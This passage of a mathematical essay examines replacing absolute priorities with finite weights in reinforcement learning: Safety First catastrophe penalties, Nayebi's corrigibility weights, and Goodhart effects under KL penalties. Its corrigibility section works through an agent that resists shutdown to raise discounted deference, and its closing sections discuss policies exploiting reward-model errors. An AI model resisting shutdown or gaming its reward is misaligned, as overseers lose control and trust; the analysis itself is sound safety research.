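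A later result also depends on spacing. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) ask whether one can convert agents that act partly at random into deterministic agents without changing which of them perform better. They mix two random agents in different proportions to produce an endless ascent of average rewards, with a further mixture above them all. In their deterministic setting every total reward is a whole number, and no whole number lies above an endless ascent of whole numbers, so no such conversion exists. They do not know whether this still holds when rewards can be any rational numbers, which do allow such an ascent, since 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on all lie below 1.

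Alexander expects readers to object that nobody has shown musical beauty to be non-Archimedean, so he also gives a mathematical example. An agent types up theories and earns applause according to their logical strength. The first theory is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Each later theory adds the statement that the one before it is consistent, and a final theory adds that all of them together are consistent. This meets the objection, but an agent can type only finite texts, and there are only countably many of those. For a countable set, Gorno and Monteiro's theorem provides a real-valued function that gives every strictly better item a higher number, even if the preference is incomplete, as long as no chain of weak preferences containing a strict one leads back to its start. The theorem also applies to songs made of finitely many notes.

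One of Alexander's examples does go further. It ranks sets by size, using the infinite sizes that Georg Cantor discovered. These sizes contain an uncountable well-ordered ascent, so they form a long order and have no utility function of any kind, although Alexander's proof uses only a countable part of the order.

### Diminishing returns

Even when one of these ascents has a utility function f, its scores must level off. Alexander observes that if f rises along the sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … but stays below f(y), its values converge to a finite limit. The differences between successive values therefore shrink towards zero, and eventually even tiny measurement errors exceed them.

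With the score 1 − 1/n, the step from xₙ to xₙ₊₁ is 1/(n(n + 1)), which is below 0.001 from n = 32 on. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the menu is x₁ to x₁₀, the maximizer almost certainly picks x₁₀, because the true scores of the top two options differ by 0.011. If the menu is the first million options, 99.9 per cent of them have true scores within 0.001 of 1, and the errors mostly determine the choice. On average, almost half of the options are truly better than the one the maximizer picks, so it does little better than picking at random.

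The flattening is necessary only if the score must leave room for an option above the whole sequence. A designer who knows that the menu stops at a million can use n itself as the score, so errors of 0.001 do no harm.

Alexander suggests that, if human intelligence is non-Archimedean, diminishing returns of this kind could help explain Spearman's law, the finding that tests of mental ability correlate less strongly with one another among people of high ability. The link is weak even then, because the argument is about endless sequences and any group of test-takers is finite. A test could give a finite group evenly spaced scores, so the argument doesn't imply that scores must flatten within the range that people reach.

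### The red and blue buttons

Spacing matters more when an agent adds up its rewards over time, because it then compares their sizes, while a maximizer that chooses once needs only their ranking. Alexander uses an example of this kind to answer the suggestion that a very large finite reward is as good as an infinite one.

An agent can press a red button or a blue button as often as it likes. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on through the powers of 2, and nothing on the others. Since an infinite reward outweighs any number of 1s, the agent should always be willing to keep pressing blue until the next infinite reward.

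If the infinite reward is replaced with 1,000,000, the agent collects 21 blue rewards and then switches to red for good. After press 2ʲ, the next blue reward takes another 2ʲ presses, which would earn 2ʲ on the red button. Waiting for blue is better when 2ʲ is 524,288 (2¹⁹), but not when it is 1,048,576 (2²⁰). This is the same switching condition as for the weighted sum in the previous section, with ε equal to one millionth. Raising the substitute reward to a billion only delays the switch by ten more blue rewards.

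Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, which makes the switch happen earlier. If each press of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1 per cent, the agent still waits through a gap of 512 presses but not one of 1,024. An infinite reward would still be infinite after any such discount.

The preference in this example also has a utility function. After any finite number of presses, the agent has collected *a* blue rewards and *b* red ones, and the true preference compares *a* first and uses *b* to break ties. Because *a* and *b* are whole numbers, the score *a* + *b*/(*b* + 1) represents the preference exactly. But this score is not a sum of fixed rewards for individual presses. In such a sum, enough red rewards would outweigh one blue reward of any finite size.

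A critic could propose making the blue reward grow with the gaps, for instance by giving 1,000,000 × 2ʲ on the press numbered 2ʲ, so that waiting would always be worthwhile. Alexander replies that this amounts to "hard-coding the correct actions into the reward function", which is possible here only because the environment is simple enough to understand completely. He says that engineering rewards this carefully would soon become intractable in the complicated environments where a highly capable agent would be useful.

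In his reply, he concedes that real-valued rewards can produce the right behaviour in his own example. His remaining claim is that such rewards would be hard to design elsewhere. That is plausible, but Proposition 5 does not support it, because the difficulty is in knowing the environment. A designer who could use infinite rewards would face the same difficulty if he did not know which outcomes deserved them.

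In the published version of his paper, Alexander argues that traditional reinforcement learning probably will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with at least human ability across most tasks. In the abstract of an early preprint, he made the stronger claim that it "cannot lead to AGI". He reasons that an AGI could at least attempt tasks with non-Archimedean rewards, which real-valued rewards cannot describe accurately. But the rewards that train an agent need not describe the value of every task it can later attempt. For example, a program that learned mathematics from ordinary numerical rewards could still try to write ever stronger theories when asked. Alexander proposes giving the agent comparisons between actions instead of numerical rewards, or using rewards from a number system that contains infinite values.

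## Risky and sequential choice: replacing an absolute priority with a large penalty

Preferences over finitely many outcomes always have a utility function, but a chooser who faces risk has to rank lotteries over those outcomes. As the first section showed, giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe rules out a utility function for lotteries even when the only outcomes are catastrophe, nothing and a dollar.

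If all probabilities are rational numbers, there are only countably many lotteries, so some utility function ranks them all correctly. An expected utility can't do this if the chance of catastrophe can be arbitrarily small, but it can if every probability is a multiple of some fixed amount, such as one in a million. In that case, two different chances of catastrophe differ by at least one in a million, so a penalty of more than a million dollars on catastrophe always outweighs the dollar.

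### The Safety First axiom

Shakerinava and colleagues turn this kind of priority into an axiom about a single critically unsafe outcome, written o†. Their Safety First axiom requires that, for any two lotteries p and q over the safe outcomes and any probability δ > 0,

δo† + (1 − δ)p ≺ q.

However good p is and however bad q is, adding the slightest chance of o† to p makes it worse than q.

Their proof that this violates continuity generalizes the first section's argument about catastrophe, nothing and a dollar. Suppose p and q are safe lotteries with p ≻ q. A mixture of p and o† is worse than q if it includes any chance of o† and better than q if it includes none, so no mixture is exactly as good as q. The proof requires only two safe outcomes that the chooser does not rank as equally good.

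Shakerinava and colleagues assume completeness, transitivity and independence for all lotteries, but continuity only for the safe ones. Hausner's theorem then gives each outcome a vector of utilities, and the Safety First axiom implies that the vector has two components. A safe outcome o gets (0, u′(o)), where u′ is an ordinary utility function for the safe outcomes, and the catastrophe o† gets (−1, 0). The first component of a lottery's expected utility is minus its chance of catastrophe. The second is its chance of safety times the expected u′ of its safe part, so it correctly ranks the safe parts of lotteries that have the same positive chance of safety.

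To cover sequences of events, they add an axiom of memorylessness, which says that past events do not affect the ranking of possible futures unless one of those events has ended the process. Suppose a safe event e with reward r(e) comes before a future whose utility vector is (u₁, u₂). If e does not end the process, the whole sequence has the vector

(u₁, (1 + u₁)r(e) + γ(e)u₂),

where γ(e) is a positive multiplier, similar to a discount factor. Since 1 + u₁ is the chance that the future is safe, the reward for e counts only in proportion to that chance. Rewards that an agent collects on the way to a catastrophe are worth nothing.

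In the paper's example, an agent moves around a grid for four steps. Moving out of a green, red or blue cell has a 0.1 chance of being unsafe, and grey cells give rewards. From the green cell, the best policy is to give up a high reward on the right and go left, which is safer. From the red cell, both directions are equally safe, so the best policy is to go right, where the total reward is higher. The agent therefore has to track both the chance of safety and the expected reward.

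### How much risk an agent accepts under a finite penalty

A common shortcut is to replace the infinitely bad outcome with a large finite penalty M. If a policy has a chance p of catastrophe and an expected benefit b, its score is b − Mp. This is M times the weighted sum from earlier sections, with −p as the first criterion, b as the second and ε = 1/M. An agent that maximizes this score accepts an extra risk Δp for any extra benefit above MΔp.

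On a grid like the one above, suppose one route has one unsafe move and a reward of 1, and another has two unsafe moves and a reward of b. The agent gets the reward only if it stays safe, which has probability 0.9 on the first route and 0.81 on the second. The routes therefore score 0.9 − 0.1M and 0.81b − 0.19M. With M = 1,000, the agent takes the more dangerous route once b exceeds about 112, whereas the Safety First axiom rules out that choice for any b.

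The table shows how much risk an agent accepts when M is one million and the alternative has no risk and no benefit. In the middle column, the agent receives the benefit whether or not the catastrophe happens, while in the last column it receives the benefit only if the catastrophe does not happen.

| Benefit | Accepts any risk below, if it keeps the benefit | Accepts any risk below, if a catastrophe cancels the benefit |
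|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 101 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000,000 | Certainty | 1 in 2 |

Suppose a designer sets the penalty M when the largest attainable benefit is 1, and the agent refuses any risk above one in a million. If the agent later finds a way to gain 100,000, it will accept a risk of almost one in ten under the same penalty. As with certain outcomes, a trade-off weight that suits one menu can be far too large for another.

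Small risks also add up over a sequence of choices. Suppose the same agent gets a million offers in turn, each with a benefit of 2 and an independent one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that ends the process. It accepts them all, even after allowing for the later benefits it might lose. No single choice looks reckless, but the probability of a catastrophe at some point is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent.

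If someone would accept a one-in-a-million risk for a benefit of 2, the penalty describes their preferences correctly. Shakerinava and colleagues note that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, which may be less common in practice. For someone with an absolute priority, the question is whether some finite penalty leads to the same choices as that priority.

### When a penalty gives the exact answer

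It sometimes does, even with infinitely many options. Shakerinava and colleagues compare methods for planning a path to a target near an unsafe region, where the cost is the path's length and the risk is the part of it inside the region. In their diagram, the penalty method's path cuts through the region, while the lexicographic method's path is longer but stays outside.

The result depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the unsafe region is a disc and the penalty is λ for each metre travelled inside. The shorter way round the edge between two points on it is at most π/2 times as long as the straight line between them. Going round therefore adds at most π/2 − 1 (about 0.57) metres for each metre of the straight path, so any λ above π/2 − 1 gives the lexicographic answer.

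A sufficient penalty always exists in a finite Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. The process has finitely many states, and in each state the agent picks one of finitely many actions. The state and action determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and it is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, where each reward is usually multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 once for each step of delay.

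Suppose there are two rewards, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the returns of a policy π on each. The agent should maximize J₁ and use J₂ only to break ties. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so two numbers exist:

- g, the smallest difference in J₁ between deterministic policies with different values of J₁;
- R, the difference between the highest and lowest J₂ of any deterministic policy.

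If ε is positive and below g/R, a deterministic policy that maximizes J₁ + εJ₂ is lexicographically optimal. (If R is zero or all policies have the same J₁, any positive ε works.)

To prove this, let π\* be a lexicographically optimal deterministic policy and π a deterministic policy with the highest weighted score. If J₁(π) were lower than J₁(π\*), the gap would be at least g, and π could make up at most εR of it through the second return. Since εR < g, π\* would have a higher score than π, which contradicts the choice of π. The two policies therefore have the same J₁. Since π has the highest score, its J₂ must be at least that of π\*, so π is also lexicographically optimal.

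The proof compares only deterministic policies, but randomizing cannot improve on the best of them. A randomized policy's pair of returns is a weighted average of the pairs that deterministic policies achieve, so it cannot be lexicographically better than the best of those pairs. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with suitable discounting, a single deterministic policy is lexicographically optimal from every starting state. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for all payoffs that have a finite expected value under every strategy, and shows that the agent may need to randomize for a broader class of payoffs.

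The result also fits an earlier section's finding that, for menus with flat sides, a small enough weight always exists if the objectives are linear. Zhong and Ye (2026) recall in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that one can write a finite discounted decision process as a linear program.

Suppose a delivery robot first decides whether to take a shortcut, which saves 5 minutes at no risk. At each of three crossings it then either waits or hurries. Hurrying saves 1 minute and has a 0.001 chance of causing an accident, but the robot continues its route even if one occurs. Let J₁ be minus the expected number of accidents and J₂ the minutes saved, without discounting. There are 16 deterministic policies, with g = 0.001 and R = 8. The condition requires ε to be below 0.000125, which means a penalty of more than 8,000 minutes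 per accident.

A smaller penalty would also work here. The best policy is to take the shortcut and never hurry. Each hurried crossing saves 1 minute and adds 0.001 accidents, or 1,000 minutes per accident, so any penalty above 1,000 leads to the best policy. The condition on g/R is stricter than necessary because it rules out trade-offs between all pairs of policies, including pairs in which both policies are far from the best.

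### Why no penalty works in every environment

Both g and R depend on the environment. A designer can set a sufficient penalty for a known, finite environment, but no finite penalty M is sufficient in every environment, because the agent accepts a catastrophe risk of 1/(2M) for a benefit of 1.

Shakerinava and colleagues need a second reward component because they want their rewards to describe a preference independently of the environment. They accept that simpler, scalar rewards may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment.

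Knowing the environment may not make g easy to find. An environment with 20 states and 4 actions in each has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, deterministic policies. If each policy has a different chance of catastrophe, at least two of those chances must differ by less than 10⁻¹². Most such near-ties are harmless, because only trade-offs that involve the best policy affect the choice. But a designer who does not know the best policy cannot easily tell which near-ties matter.

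Very large penalties can also make computer arithmetic too imprecise to register small benefits. Suppose g is 10⁻⁹ and R is 10⁶. The condition then requires a penalty above 10¹⁵. Standard double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, and near 10¹⁵ neighbouring numbers are 0.125 apart, so adding a benefit of 0.05 to a score of that size has no effect.

Writing the score differently can reduce the rounding error. If the program multiplies 10¹⁵ by the chance of safety, every reasonably safe policy scores near 10¹⁵. If it instead subtracts 10¹⁵ times the chance of catastrophe, a policy with a 0.001 chance of catastrophe scores near −10¹², where neighbouring double-precision numbers are only about 0.0001 apart. In single precision, which is common in machine learning, neighbouring numbers near 10¹⁵ are about 67 million apart. That gap is far larger than the whole range of the second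 return, so the score would almost never reflect that return.

With more than two priorities, the weights grow quickly. Under the standard scheme that Letsios and Misener describe, each priority weighs B times as much as the next. With ten priorities and B = 1,000, the first weighs 10²⁷ times as much as the last, a range far too wide for exact addition in double precision.

An imperfect search for the best policy can also lower J₂. Suppose a planner finds a deterministic policy whose score J₁ + εJ₂ is within η of the highest. If η is below g − εR, the policy still has the best possible J₁, by the same argument as before, but its J₂ can fall short by as much as η/ε. For example, if g = 10⁻⁹, R = 10⁶, ε = 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ and η = 10⁻¹², J₁ is the best possible but J₂ can be 2,000 too low. Reducing ε protects the first priority but makes errors in the second harder for the planner to detect.

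When the agent has to learn the risks from experience, the amount of data is also a limit. If the chance of a catastrophe is near one in a million, estimating it with a typical error of 10⁻⁹ takes about a trillion trials. The algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) handle the rewards in order of priority instead of adding them up, so they avoid the huge weights, but they still have to estimate the returns.

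### Matching the best policy and matching the whole ranking

The g/R condition may seem to conflict with a theorem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). The theorem is that a single scalar, Markovian reward, meaning one number that depends only on the current state and action, cannot express a lexicographic objective except in degenerate cases. A weighted sum of two such rewards is also scalar and Markovian.

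The two results are consistent because they use different standards. Skalse and Abate call a problem with several rewards equivalent to one with a single reward if both have the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor, and rank all policies the same way. Sharing a best policy is not enough. The ranking includes randomized policies, of which there are uncountably many, whereas the g/R condition concerns the finitely many deterministic policies.

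Their first theorem is that if a single reward can express an objective, some weighted sum of the original rewards can too. It follows that no single reward can express a lexicographic objective if at least two of the original rewards are non-trivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other. A reward is trivial if every policy gets the same return on it. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same way, and opposite if one ranking reverses the other. If no two rewards meet this condition, the first non-trivial reward alone determines how the lexicographic objective ranks policies.

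Plotting each policy as a point, with J₁ on the horizontal axis and J₂ on the vertical axis, shows why weighted sums fail with two rewards. Outside the degenerate cases, the points for all randomized policies fill a region with positive area. If J₂ has any weight, the lines of equal score are not vertical, so some policies with different values of J₁ get the same score. If J₂ has no weight, the lines are vertical, and policies that differ only in J₂ get the same score. The lexicographic order never ties the two policies in such a pair. Non-linear functions of the two returns also fail, because the region contains enough of the lexicographic plane to rule out any utility function.

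The delivery robot shows how the required penalty depends on the standard:

- A penalty above 1,000 minutes per accident leads to the best policy.
- Ranking all 16 deterministic policies correctly takes more than 6,000. At 5,000, taking the shortcut and hurrying once scores 6 − 5 = 1, while waiting everywhere without the shortcut scores 0, even though the second policy is safer. The g/R condition, which requires more than 8,000, is always enough to rank the deterministic policies correctly.
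- No penalty ranks all the randomized policies correctly. At 10,000, a robot that takes the shortcut and hurries at one crossing with probability 0.5 scores 5.5 − 5 = 0.5, again more than the safer policy's 0. A larger penalty corrects this pair, but a smaller probability of hurrying then produces another error.

Skalse and Abate chose the stricter standard because the question would otherwise be "rather trivial". If expressing a task only meant making a desired policy optimal, a designer could express any stationary deterministic policy with a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. But to write down this reward, the designer must already know the best policy, whereas a weighted sum requires only the two original rewards and a small enough ε.

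Their second reason is that training rarely finds the best policy in complex problems such as robotics, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does produce. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the same reason for comparing 17 ways of specifying objectives by the rankings they can express. If the robot's training never found the best policy and the choice was between the two policies in the second item above, a penalty of 5,000 would favour the one with accidents.

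This is a good reason to look beyond the best policy, but a reward fails their test if it misranks even one pair, however small the mistake. As under certainty, a weighted sum reverses a pair only if the two policies differ in J₁ by less than ε times the range of J₂. A designer who would tolerate a loss of that size can therefore use a weighted sum, even though none is equivalent to the lexicographic objective.

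### Weight gaps in a design for corrigible agents

Nayebi's design for agents that accept correction and shutdown assigns decreasing weights, α₁ to α₅, to deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and task usefulness.

Nayebi motivates the design with a theorem that no single reward can make an agent corrigible, meaning open to correction and shutdown, in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, one action permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice any genuine reward. An agent that maximizes its rewards takes this action whenever it can. But the weighted total of the five terms is also a single number, so splitting the reward into terms does not by itself avoid the problem. The later proofs work because they assume a limit on what each term can contribute in any round.

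In each round, the agent can act without approval, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it. Deference is +1 if it waits and −1 otherwise, so replacing an unapproved action with waiting raises the deference term by 2. It cannot lower the off-switch term, because waiting leaves the switch intact. Under the limits that the earlier section gave, including the limit B on the size of the task utility, the other terms can fall by at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ in total, so waiting always pays if

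α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅.

The g/R argument applies again, with 2 as the gap in the first criterion and the combined range of the lower terms as R. The impact term also needs a fixed gap, so the proof assumes that the impact penalty takes only finitely many values, which gives the smallest non-zero penalty a definite size, |c|. Under conditions of this kind, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in a single round waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has no measured impact, and only then pursues the task.

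A second theorem allows for errors in learning the terms and in planning. Its three safety margins are the guaranteed gains from replacing an unapproved action with waiting, a lie with the truth, and a high-impact choice with a low-impact one. If E is the planner's error plus four times the largest error in the learned total, the chance of any such failure is at most E times the sum of the reciprocals of the margins.

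For example, suppose the weights are 4,000, 3,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 1, with B = 10 and |c| = 0.1. The margins are then 2,980, 2,980 and 80, and their reciprocals add up to about 0.013. If the combined error is 4, the chance of failure is at most about 5 per cent. Keeping the error that small requires accurate learning, because an error of 0.0001 in every term can change the total by 1. Multiplying all the weights by ten does not help, because it increases the margins and the effect of each learning error by the same factor.

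The guarantee becomes much weaker over many rounds, because a choice that is better now can lead to worse rounds later. Nayebi's theorem for this case requires each margin to exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. This is the most that all later rounds together could lose. Nayebi notes that for γ of at least 1/2, increasing α₁ alone cannot satisfy the condition, and suggests clipping the rewards to tighten the bound.

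The condition is stricter than that. The margin for impact is less than α₄, because |c| is at most 1. The sum in brackets is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so the discount factor must be below 1/9. The next round would then count less than a ninth as much as the current one, whereas reinforcement learning commonly uses discount factors above 0.9. Nayebi proposes that future schemes widen the gaps as γ approaches 1, but no choice of weights satisfies this condition when γ is 1/9 or more.

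Even when γ is below 1/9, the theorem's bound on the chance of failure grows quickly with the number of rounds T. It contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹, which for ten rounds is more than 9⁹, or about 387 million. Unless the errors in learning and planning are extremely small, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

These limits are partly due to a cautious proof, which assumes that correcting one choice could turn every later round from the best possible to the worst. Analyzing a particular environment in more detail could give a better guarantee. But some of the danger is real. Suppose the agent earns +1 for each round in which it waits, −1 for acting without approval and nothing after a shutdown. A human is about to shut it down, and one unapproved action would permanently prevent this. With γ = 0.9, waiting and accepting the shutdown gives a total deference of 1, while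 acting now and waiting in every later round gives −1 + 9 = 8.

An agent that maximized only its discounted deference would resist the shutdown, because it would give up deference now for more deference later. Wider gaps between the weights would not change this, and neither would a true lexicographic order, because giving first priority to a total over time still permits a violation at any step where that raises the total.

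The proofs also assume that the agent keeps its original five terms. Nayebi proves that if an attacker overwrites them, no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the safety conditions. Nayebi also shows that a randomized test can check for violations over a limited number of steps in a reasonable time.

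## Goodhart's law when there is no true utility function

Most mathematical work on Goodhart's law assumes that every option has a true utility V and that a maximizer uses a proxy U instead, with error U − V. If the error never exceeds δ in either direction, the option that maximizes the proxy has a true utility at most 2δ below the best available.

To prove this, let â be the option with the highest U and a\* the option with the highest V. Then

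V(â) ≥ U(â) − δ ≥ U(a\*) − δ ≥ V(a\*) − 2δ.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no option has a higher U than â. No smaller limit on the loss would hold in general. Suppose two options have true utilities of 0 and 2, and the proxy overrates the first by 1 and underrates the second by 1. Both then score 1, so the maximizer may pick the worse option and lose 2 in true utility.

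### Measuring the error without a true utility

A non-representable order has no V, so the error U − V and the guarantee are undefined. A designer could use a closer approximation as a stand-in for V. Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1, the proxy is x + 0.01y and the stand-in is x + 0.001y. Their values differ by at most 0.009, so the guarantee applies. But the stand-in also misranks some pairs, and a smaller weight would misrank fewer, so the choice of 0.001 is arbitrary. A proxy can also be close to the stand-in and still ignore the second criterion completely, as x alone does while staying within 0.001 of it.

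The guarantee still applies to the first criterion. If we treat x as the true utility and εy as the error, and subtract a constant to centre the error on zero, the guarantee limits the loss in x to ε times the range of y, the same limit as in an earlier section.

A full description of the mistake includes the loss in each criterion, which is how much less x and y the chosen option has than the true optimum. On the quarter-circle menu with ε = 0.1, maximizing the weighted sum loses 0.005 of x and gains 0.0995 of y. When 1 per cent of 1,000 options reach the ceiling x = 1, maximizing x alone and breaking ties at random loses no x but about 0.4 of y.

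Rescaling either criterion changes these losses. The share of better options depends only on how the options are ordered and, for an infinite menu, on a probability distribution over them. If no options tie, a random pick has an average share of one half, so a maximizer whose average share reaches one half does no better than chance. The share can hide a failure on the second criterion, as in the ceiling example, so the losses are worth reporting too.

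### When harder selection stops improving x

If errors have no upper limit, the 2δ guarantee does not apply, and the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding z falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that its product with eᵗᶻ grows without limit as z increases, for every t > 0. Lognormal distributions have heavy tails, as do distributions in which this probability is 1/z². Normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

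Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when someone accepts only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold t, and then raises t. The score is the true utility V plus an error. They prove that the expected V of the accepted options returns to its ordinary average if four conditions hold:

- V and the error are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, usually only one of them is large.
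- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than the tail of the error. Specifically, for some p > 1, tᵖ times the probability that V exceeds t, divided by the probability that the error exceeds t, tends to zero.

In this case, selecting hard on the proxy is no better than not selecting at all, a result Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem can be applied to the weighted sum x + εy by treating x as the true utility and εy as the error. This is reasonable when x has absolute priority, because y should not matter when two options differ in x. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, and y is independent of x, with a minimum of 1 and a probability of 1/s² of exceeding any larger number s. Then all four conditions hold, the last trivially because x never exceeds 1.

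An option with a given x passes the threshold t if y exceeds (t − x)/ε. For t of at least 1 + ε, this has probability ε²/(t − x)². The factor ε² is the same for every x, so it cancels out of the expected x of the accepted options, which is

t − t(t − 1) ln(t/(t − 1)).

This tends to 0.5 as t grows, for any ε. The proportion of options that pass is ε²/(t(t − 1)).

| Threshold t | Expected x of accepted options | Options passing, ε = 0.1 | Options passing, ε = 0.01 | Options passing, ε = 0.001 |
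|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.84 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 5 | 0.54 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 90 million |

A smaller weight therefore only delays the failure. Dividing ε by 10 means the chooser must search 100 times as many options before the expected x falls to the same level.

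Moderate selection still works well. With ε = 0.01, accepting the best-scoring 2.5 per cent of options raises the expected x from 0.5 to its maximum of about 0.975. Since x is uniform, the average share of options better than the one chosen is 1 minus the expected x, so it falls from one half to 2.5 per cent and then climbs back towards one half as selection becomes stricter. If a maximizer takes the highest-scoring of n random options, its expected x also returns to 0.5 as n grows.

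This menu has options with both a high x and a high y, unlike the menus with a forced trade-off in an earlier section. The failure occurs because a very high score is almost no evidence about x. To score above 100, an option with x = 1 needs an error above 99, and an option with x = 0 needs an error above 100. With this heavy tail, an error above 99 is only about 2 per cent more likely than an error above 100.

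Lighter tails give different results:

- If y has an exponential distribution with mean 1, an option with x = 1 is e^(1/ε) times as likely to pass as one with x = 0, at every threshold above 1. The expected x therefore stays at about 1 − ε, however hard the selection.
- If y is normal, this ratio grows without limit as the threshold rises, and the expected x approaches 1.
- If y lies between 0 and 1, every accepted option has x > t − ε. The highest possible score is 1 + ε, so x approaches 1 as t approaches that limit. With ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 1.005, every accepted option has x above 0.995. This holds even if x and y are dependent, as long as some options pass.

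Kwa and colleagues prove a similar positive result for errors with very light tails, including normal errors but not exponential ones. If the error is independent of V and V has no upper limit, the expected V of the accepted options grows without limit.

Replacing y with σ(y), as in the bounded weighted sum, removes the heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting a reward in this way can distort the goal. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, has no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. This objection does not apply to y when a lexicographic chooser faces no risk, because only the ranking of y values matters and σ preserves it, but it does apply to lotteries, where the expected value of σ(y) can rank two gambles differently from the expected value of y.

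### Penalizing unusual behaviour

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict human ratings, and then train the language model to score highly on it. To limit the effect of errors in the reward model, they usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities P have moved from the original probabilities Q. The divergence is the sum of P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)) over all outputs a.

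Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty cannot control rewards that are heavy-tailed under the original model. For any target average reward, some policy exceeds it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They construct a policy whose reward exceeds a high level t with probability c/t. These high rewards add at least about c to the average, and the KL divergence needed to make them this likely shrinks to zero as t rises.

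In the worked case, y exceeds a million with probability 1 in a trillion. Suppose a trained model raises this to 1 in 10,000 and changes nothing else. The average y rises by about 200, so with ε = 0.01 the average score rises by 2, while the average x stays at 0.5. The KL divergence is only about 0.0017. A model that used the same divergence to improve x could raise the average x by at most about 0.017.

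The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to let both the reward and the divergence grow, possibly with good results. They consider failure more likely when developers hold the divergence near a fixed target. With light tails, by contrast, a limit on the divergence also limits how far the average reward can move. If the error and true utility are light-tailed and independent, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes expected true utility grow without limit.

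They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The smaller model's rewards on random text looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's rewards on the language model's text. Starling's rewards on random text were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail.

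Random samples seldom reach the extremes, so the researchers also used a search algorithm to find inputs that the Starling reward model scores highly. The best one scored about 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A language model that produced this input 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. This is far from the heavy-tailed case, in which a tiny divergence yields a large reward. The search covered only a small part of the possible inputs, and the results concern only two reward models.

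### When the error depends on true value

Kwa and colleagues recount that in 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, true performance eventually fell as optimization against small reward models increased. Light-tailed errors that were independent of true value would not cause this. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on true value, since outputs that exploit a reward model's mistakes may also have features that people dislike. They add that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy-tailed errors.

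These experiments test imperfect proxies for a goal that has a numerical value, so they are not evidence about preferences without a utility function. But dependence matters just as much for the weighted sum. Keep the distributions of x and y from the worked case and change only how the two are related. With ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 2, there are three very different results:

- If x = 1 − 1/y², options with more y also have more x, and every accepted option has x of at least 0.9999.
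- If x and y are independent, the expected x is 0.61.
- If x = 1/y², options with more y have less x, and every accepted option has x below 0.00003.

In all three cases, x is uniform between 0 and 1 and y has the same heavy tail, so a designer cannot predict from the tails alone whether hard selection will bring x to its maximum, average or minimum.

Requiring the error to average zero at every level of true utility does not solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues give an example where true utility, V, has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. When the threshold is high, nearly all accepted options have V between −1 and 1, because only those options have errors. The expected V of accepted options tends to 1, not to 0 as they state, because within that range, as the threshold rises, options with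 higher V become increasingly more likely to pass than those with lower V. Their conclusion still holds, since V has no upper limit and selection fails to raise its expected value beyond 1.

### Leaving a criterion out

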